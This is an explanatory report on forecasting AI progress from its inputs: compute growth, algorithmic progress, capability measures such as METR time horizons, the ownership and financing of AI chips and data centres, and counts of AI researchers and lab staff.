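# Compute growth and research effort as grounds for forecasting AI progress

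## The inputs to AI progress and the forecast built on them

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often work from its inputs, the resources that developers put into improving AI systems. Developers have put in more every year since about 2020, and the systems have become more capable over the same period. The resources look set to keep growing, so the systems should keep getting more capable.

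Forecasters count three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the amount of calculation available to AI developers, or the hardware that supplies it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Research effort is the labour that people or AI systems put into improving AI. The three depend on one another because researchers find the better methods and need compute to test them.

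Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to make a single model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Experiment compute is used for research runs that never become a released product, such as training a small model to test a new method. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether to answer a question or work on a long task. Growth in one of these is a poor guide to growth in the others. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given time) has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A developer can enlarge its biggest training run faster than chipmakers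 add capacity by giving the run a larger share of its chips or more months, but not indefinitely.

### Why the accounts start around 2020

In January 2020 a group mostly at OpenAI put numbers on what a larger model buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each they recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, so long as the other factors did not hold it back. For compute, with model size chosen well, the law was roughly

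L = (K / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and K a constant. Each doubling of compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These are steeply diminishing returns, as the authors acknowledged, but they are regular ones. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and whether the network was deep or wide hardly mattered.

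Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the trend had to level off eventually, since no model can predict language perfectly. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They left open whether a lower loss would make a model better at tasks people care about.

OpenAI partly answered that with GPT-3 in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight departure, and performance also rose on a broad range of language tasks. One of these was LAMBADA, in which a model must use the context of a passage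 to predict its last word. Other researchers had found that doubling model size improved results on LAMBADA by only 1.5%, and had concluded that continuing to add hardware and data was not the way forward. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against a previous best of 68%. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

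Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the original law in 2022 with one in which loss equals a fixed floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that following the newer law cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of the time. Developers have also used far more compute than the level at which the 2020 equations were supposed to fail. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The constants have changed, but multiplying the inputs still gives a predictable improvement, and forecasters extrapolate this relation.

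### Effective compute

A training recipe that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to four helps a developer as much as two to four times the chips. Forecasters combine both in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. Erdil and Besiroglu give the simplest case in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). If each year's methods reach a fixed performance with half the compute of the year before, effective compute doubles every year, even for a developer who buys no new hardware.

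Ho and colleagues estimated, from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8× a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and not later improvements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason in steps. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave Filan an example of the savings in money in the 2024 interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700, against the $100,000 or so that he guessed the original had cost in 2019. Cheaper chips account for some of that fall.

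Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. The two multiply, so effective compute grows 15× in one year and 225× in two. The table compares this case with two slower ones.

| Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | After two years | Time to reach 225× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 225× | 2 years |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 36× | about 3 years |
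| 2× | 2× | 4× | 16× | about 3.9 years |

If compute growth drops to 2× a year and nothing else changes, a developer's combined gain from compute and algorithms after two years is 36× instead of 225×. These totals exaggerate the loss. Under a power law, the number of multiplications matters, which is why Sevilla recommends thinking in orders of magnitude. Growth falls from 1.18 orders of magnitude a year to 0.78, about two thirds of its former pace. The last row allows for the possibility that a hardware slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress, which may itself depend on experiment compute. The 2× for algorithms is only an illustration.

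Multiplying the two factors also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their statistical model in which new methods change the exponents of the scaling law, so that the saving depends on the size of the model being trained. These versions fitted the data nearly as well as the one they chose. The figure of 3× a year is therefore best read as an average over the models of that period, and it could be quite wrong for a much larger model.

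### Two measures of capability

Capability, unlike the inputs to AI progress, has no natural unit, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The short ones, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, while one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and had AI agents attempt the same set. For each agent they then fitted a curve, p = σ(b(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, b the steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The agent succeeds half the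 time when t equals h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works unattended, and agents usually finish faster than people do. The two hours are also not those of an experienced employee. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people behind the human times to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project, and on some of METR's own code such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

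The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, and it then no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(a(capability − difficulty)), with one capability number for each model and a difficulty and a slope, a, for each benchmark. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, all these numbers can be estimated together, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and intends a ten-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to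 a doubling of METR's time horizon. A single number hides specialisation, though. Claude models did better than their capability score implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The index is fitted without dates or training compute, so its steady climb over time is a finding, not an assumption. The capability scores also match the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well (R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). Both measures rely on problems with checkable answers, however, which weakens the support this agreement provides. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its human sample is small and biased. METR has warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it used through mid-2026. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),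 an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at work that required judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Tenfold increases in the time horizon are not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent speed of earlier progress may come from systems crossing the range between 2 and 30 minutes. That cannot explain growth since early 2025, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

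### The argument and where the four views part from it

The forecast from inputs, written out as an argument, runs as follows.

1. The inputs to AI progress have grown at a steady rate since about 2020.
2. Capability has risen with them.
3. The inputs will keep growing.
4. So capability will keep rising.

The conclusion follows only if the relation in premise 2 also holds at scales where nobody has yet trained a model. "Keep growing" also has to mean "keep multiplying", because under a power law, a developer who adds the same amount of compute every year gets less from each addition.

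People who think growing inputs will sustain AI progress to 2030 accept all three premises. Most of the evidence they need concerns premise 3, because they must show that money, chips and electricity will be available in particular years.

Those who expect compute growth to slow reject premise 3, at least for the rate seen so far, but they can still expect progress to continue. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, then under the second row of the table, a horizon that had been doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, would double about every six months.

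People who think new ideas are needed dispute premise 2. They can accept that scores have risen with inputs and still deny that the scores measure the abilities in question, or that current methods will keep producing similar gains. If they are right, more compute would improve results on the same kinds of problems, but the missing abilities would depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

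Those who expect AI systems to supply the research effort think premise 3 errs in the other direction. Research effort has so far grown as fast as laboratories could hire. If AI systems can do the research, effort could grow as fast as developers can add chips and improve the models that run on them, and forecasts based on the past rate of algorithmic progress would be too low. How much this speeds up progress depends on whether methods improve mainly through researchers' labour or through the compute used in experiments.

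Premise 1 is common ground among the four, although the rate of growth depends a good deal on which input one counts.

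## How much computing power has been built since 2020, and who paid for it

Compute has grown by between 2.5× and 5× a year, depending on the measure. The top of that range is for the largest training runs, and most measures of hardware are lower. The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025. Growth in the chips sold each quarter has been 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. A summary of the same analysis, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Spending on compute has risen 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic, according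 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The table gives hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (4× to 6×) | since 2020 | FLOP in one training run | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019 to 2025 | operations per second | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
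| AI chips sold each quarter, earlier estimate | 3.3× (2.7× to 4.1×) | since 2022 | H100-equivalents | Emberson |
| AI chips sold each quarter, later estimate | 2.5×, after about 6× in 2023 | since 2024 | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI chips | about 3× | 2025 | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× (2.3× to 5.1×) | since August 2024 | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
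| OpenAI's compute | about 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | as of November 2026 | dollars | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | as of November 2026 | dollars | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI produced almost all of these figures, so their consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them. However, Epoch used different sources for each, from company accounts to satellite photographs.

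### Where the figures come from

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies heavily on their revenue to estimate the number. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between the types of chip on sale, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each were sold. It converts each type into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

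Adding up sales gives an estimate of the total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* gives 17.1 million, and Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025. These totals include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the other designers, so they cannot show how fast the stock has grown since 2020. The missing years matter little for the present total, because if sales multiply by 2.5 each year, the latest two years account for 84% of everything ever sold.

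Peak arithmetic speed doesn't fully measure the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that, with both included, this capacity had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for computing capacity alone.

For most data centres, Epoch AI estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates how much computing that power could run, given the efficiency of the owner's usual chips. In September 2024 the largest data centre was Colossus 1, owned by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. By May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of 760,000. Between those dates, the lead moved back and forth among xAI, Meta, Microsoft's site in Atlanta and Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. The growth rate is based on only ten observations,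 so Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors in the sizes and dates. In 90% of the results, growth was between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. By November 2026 the largest site was xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, assuming OpenAI's chips match what Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bills. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, but the bills imply a higher figure for the end of 2024, about 506,000 H100-equivalents.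 OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5× in 2025 according to the power figures, but only about 3.2× according to the bills. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they need fewer assumptions.

The estimate for Anthropic, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is less reliable because it depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. This could be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

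Training compute is the least certain figure for recent models. Outsiders can estimate it from a model's number of parameters and amount of training data, as with GPT-3, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, have disclosed little of this information since early 2025. There is no known public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run.

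If training compute grew 5× a year, the largest run one year after Grok 4 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The New Carlisle site, which had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, could have completed a run of that size in about two months at a third of its peak speed. The hardware therefore existed, but outsiders do not know whether anyone did such a run.

### Why the rates differ

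When the growth rate of sales changes, the total stock of compute grows at a different rate from sales. Suppose customers buy one unit of compute in the first year, six in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. The stock at the end of each year is then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units. Sales grow 2.5× in both the third and fourth years, but the stock grows 3.1× and then 2.7×.

Sales of AI chips grew about 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI estimates that sales have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, while the stock still tripled in 2025. Epoch AI described its earlier estimate of 3.3× as growth in global computing capacity, but Emberson fitted it to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards. It therefore includes the 2023 surge, which helps explain why it is higher than 2.5×.

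Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024. The evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia was between two generations of chips and had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. By contrast, the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Better chips raise total computing power even when the number of chips stays the same. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the number of chips in the leading machines and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. The machines' hardware cost rose 1.9× a year and their electrical power needs 2.0×, both more slowly than their computing power. Among the largest data centres, the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months since 2024 and the record for computing power every seven, so computing per watt at these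 sites must have improved by about 1.4× a year.

AI chips have also become more cost-effective, historically by about 30% a year. In 2025, the hyperscalers, the firms that run very large cloud data centres, increased their capital expenditure by about 70%, while newly installed compute grew 2.7×. Combined with the usual 30% gain in cost-effectiveness, the extra spending would account for growth of 2.2×. The rest might come from an unusually large improvement in the latest chips, from hyperscalers shifting money from other equipment to AI, or from other buyers.

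OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's because the company took a larger share of the total. The largest training runs can grow even faster, by lasting longer or using more of a developer's chips. Training compute has grown about twice as fast each year as the leading supercomputers and about 1.25 times as fast as OpenAI's compute, though these growth rates cover different periods.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from longer runs. OpenAI had room to enlarge its final runs, because most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. But research and training together took about half of its compute in 2025, a smaller share than the year before. At Anthropic, research and training still took most of the compute spending in 2025, with $4.1 billion spent on training, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs and larger shares can each raise training compute for only a few years,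 because a model that takes years to train would be out of date on release, and a run cannot use more than all of a developer's chips.

### How large technology firms became the main funders

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, which buy and install the chips. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* points out.

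AI laboratories' spending on compute has grown quickly. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, then nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Capital expenditure (capex), a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, provides the longest record of who paid for the hardware. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $93 billion in 2020, according to their annual reports. Hyperscaler capex quadrupled between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so most of the increase since 2020 came after GPT-4. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for all of 2026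 at nearly $700 billion.

Capex overstates spending on AI chips, and the firms do not publish how much of it goes to AI. Some of the money pays for capacity that will open later. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products accounted for about 30% of capex at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of its capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Its capex was $35.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to GeekWire's *Amazon's Anthropic investment boosts its quarterly profits by $9.5B*.

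The next table compares each firm's capex with the AI compute it owns. The ownership figures are from Epoch AI, via longform.social for the four firms other than Google.

| Firm | Capex in 2025 | AI compute owned, H100-equivalents | Ties with AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $90 billion | about 5 million | owns Google DeepMind; rents compute to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | just under 3.5 million | rents compute to OpenAI |
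| Amazon | highest of the five | about 2.5 million | invests in Anthropic; rents compute to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | $72 billion | about 2.3 million | has its own laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Oracle | about $35 billion | just over 1 million | rents compute to OpenAI and Meta |

Epoch AI estimates that these five firms owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Its earlier estimate showed the share rising from about 60% to two thirds, so the increase is better established than the exact level.

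Epoch AI bases its estimate of who owns Nvidia's chips on Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capex. It credits all of the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies. This raises the hyperscalers' share well above half, since, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, TPUs supply about three quarters of Google's compute. Ownership is also concentrated by country. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

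Cloud firms invest in AI laboratories, which in turn buy computing power from them. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's compute. Amazon's investment could cover at most a quarter of that spending, so Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

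Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the proceeds when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

Lenders are financing a growing share of the buildout. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt tied to Anthropic's infrastructure alone. As of June 2026, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. By early 2026, investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product, double its earlier share.

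### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the three add up to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Their share depends on how long installation takes, because many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were not yet installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to bring new hardware into service. If all buyers took one quarter, about 16 million were running and the three laboratories had 22% of them, while if buyers took two quarters, 12 million were running and the share was 30%. Cloud firms also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could account for up to another 5% of the world total.

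The compute available to Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is harder to estimate because they share hardware with the rest of their companies. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's compute. Its median estimates from September put their combined compute at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if chips take three months to install and about half if they take six. DeepMind alone could have anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

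The rest of the world's compute goes to many uses. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and many firms run models that anyone can download. Others use AI chips for images, video, biology, robotics or recommendations.

An AI lab can increase its compute faster than the supply of chips grows for a while, by outbidding other users. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's. OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15% to 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. Part of their growth has come from taking a larger share of the chips, so forecasts that extend it for more than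 a few years must assume that the chip supply will grow faster.

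## How many people work on AI, and where

Research effort has no standard unit, whereas compute can be measured in H100s. Counts of people working on AI range from about 21,000 (technical staff at ten firms) to nearly 28 million (Americans in any occupation connected with AI). Growth rates also vary, from 3% a year for new doctorates to 152% for Anthropic's research and engineering staff.

### Papers and conferences

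Publication counts are one of the longest records of AI research. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in computer science in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. Growth averaged 8.8% a year over that period but was only 6.3% in 2024. The count covers work in English, and a program identifies the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Much of this work has little to do with frontier models. Only about 34,000 of the 2024 papers concerned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

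Total attendance at the main AI conferences was about 101,000 in 2025, counting people once for each conference they attended. NeurIPS, the largest, drew 26,000 people, and two other leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, drew 11,000 and 8,000. Comparisons between years are unreliable because several conferences moved online during the pandemic and some still let people attend remotely.

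Submissions have grown much faster than published papers. *Submission Tsunami at NeurIPS 2025*, a post on an unofficial forum, puts submissions to the main track at roughly 25,000, up from 3,240 in 2017, or growth of 29% a year. Such totals depend on what the compiler includes. Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*, for example, counts papers that authors withdrew before a decision and papers that organisers rejected without review.

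Submissions can also rise without any new researchers. According to the forum post, about 20,000 of the 25,000 papers would probably be rejected, and authors can send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it counts again. Language models have also made papers quicker to write, and the post mentions complaints that authors used them to reword old ideas. The number of published papers grew more slowly than usual in 2024, so help from AI had not yet caused a surge in that larger count.

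### People who build AI systems

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has tried to count only the people who build AI systems. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 519,000 of them in March 2026, or 0.3% of its workers. CSET's earlier definition, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million.

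The new method starts from job postings, because people with the same job title can do very different work. Experts read 1,023 postings and marked 230 as AI development jobs. A posting qualified if the job contributed directly to the technical development of an AI system. In doubtful cases, the job also had to require technical knowledge of AI. Project managers on AI products could therefore count, while analysts who used AI tools did not.

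The researchers then wrote more than 60 labelling rules. One rule accepts postings that mention building machine learning pipelines, another excludes lawyers, and some query a language model. Software combined the rules' outputs to label 50,000 postings, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on these. On another 108 hand-labelled postings, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI jobs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63.

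CSET estimates the number of AI developers in each occupation by multiplying the number of people employed in it by the share of its job postings that the classifier flagged. The classifier flagged 94% of postings for machine learning engineers and 52% of those for data scientists. So 1,000 data scientists count as 520 AI developers, whereas the older method would count all 1,000 if their occupation was on its list. The new total is less than 2% of the older method's 28 million, so most of those 28 million must work in occupations where few people build AI.

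The new count is still rough. It assumes that an occupation's postings resemble the jobs people already hold in it, which nobody has tested directly for AI work. The result on the 108 postings is also weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on the full set, because 42% of the test postings were AI jobs, while the classifier flagged only 0.8% of all American postings in 2025. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary postings, about half of the postings it flagged that year would not be for AI jobs.

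Zeki Data, a British data company, instead identifies people by their output, such as papers, data sets and models. In figures published by Stanford HAI, it counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, less than half of CSET's total. India had about 50,000, Germany 49,000 and the United Kingdom 34,000. Zeki's count leaves out China, so a world total based on it would miss a large part of the field. China published more than twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2024 and contributed to 41 of that year's 100 most-cited, while the United States contributed to 46.

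Neither count shows how fast the workforce has grown, so forecasters often turn to job postings. The *AI Talent Report* from Biden's Council of Economic Advisers found that American postings for AI software jobs grew 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022. By 2023, postings that required AI skills were only 257% above their 2015 level, or 17% growth a year. Much of the difference probably comes from 2023, when CSET also recorded a fall. Employers can stop advertising without dismissing anyone, so postings fluctuate more than employment does.

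### Staff at the leading laboratories

AI labs rarely disclose how many researchers they employ, and most public figures cover all staff. The Information reported totals for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives estimates from about September 2025, mostly from market research firms. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives a later figure for OpenAI, from when it planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. OpenAI would have needed to hire about 12 people a day to reach that target, so the figure dates from around March of that year.

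The latest evidence of Anthropic's headcount is its filing for a stock market listing. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest 12 months, which implies at least 5,000 employees.

| Laboratory | Date | All staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | early 2023 | 375 | The Information |
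| OpenAI | late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | about September 2025 | 7,400 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| OpenAI | about March 2026 | 4,500 | Business Chief |
| Anthropic | early 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | about September 2025 | 2,300 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Anthropic | latest 12 months, 2026 | at least 5,000 | calculated from Mint |
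| Google DeepMind | about September 2025 | 6,700 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |

The figure of 7,400 employees for OpenAI is almost certainly too high, and the company did not lose 40% of its staff in six months, as that figure would imply. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the larger estimates. Excluding that figure, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.1× a year between late 2023 and March 2026. DeepMind's total is hard to compare with the other two because, as Epoch AI's *AI companies* points out, many of OpenAI's employees work in support roles that other parts of Google fill for DeepMind.

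Zeki also counted technical staff separately and found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The count excludes managers, interns and sales staff, and may be too low because it depends on public information. Since 2022 these roles have grown 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind.

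Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown only 23% a year, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic started small and partly because they recruit from their rivals, which adds nothing to the total. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

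Total staff will probably be a worse guide to research effort from now on. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in March 2026 research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles, compared with 31% for sales and related work. At OpenAI the shares were 7% and 28%. A single posting may lead to ten hires or none, but both companies are recruiting more people to sell models than to do research.

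The AI labs cannot keep growing at these rates for long. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* takes a growth rate of 3× a year from Epoch AI's counts of Anthropic's staff and extends it to 2033, when the company would have 9.4 million employees. The entire American technology industry currently employs fewer people than that, at 6.4 million.

### What firms and universities each produce

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI listed for 2025. Academia produced one, and industry and academia produced five together. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, based on advances in performance, historical importance or high citation counts. Academia wrote 68% of the 2024 AI papers whose authors have a known affiliation, and industry wrote 11%.

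The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. These figures overstate the decline because papers that firms write with universities are counted separately. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, and Microsoft to five. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

Some of the decline may reflect work that firms no longer publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Those rules may have come too late to explain much of the fall by 2024, but the gap between research and publication had appeared earlier. *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) compared papers with job postings at Apple, Amazon, Facebook,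 Google and Microsoft. Between 2013 and 2019, the number of AI papers a year stayed roughly flat, while postings for researchers skilled in machine learning rose more than sevenfold. The firms may have withheld more of their results, or each paper may have required more work. Either way, a forecaster who used papers to measure research effort would have missed most of the growth at these firms.

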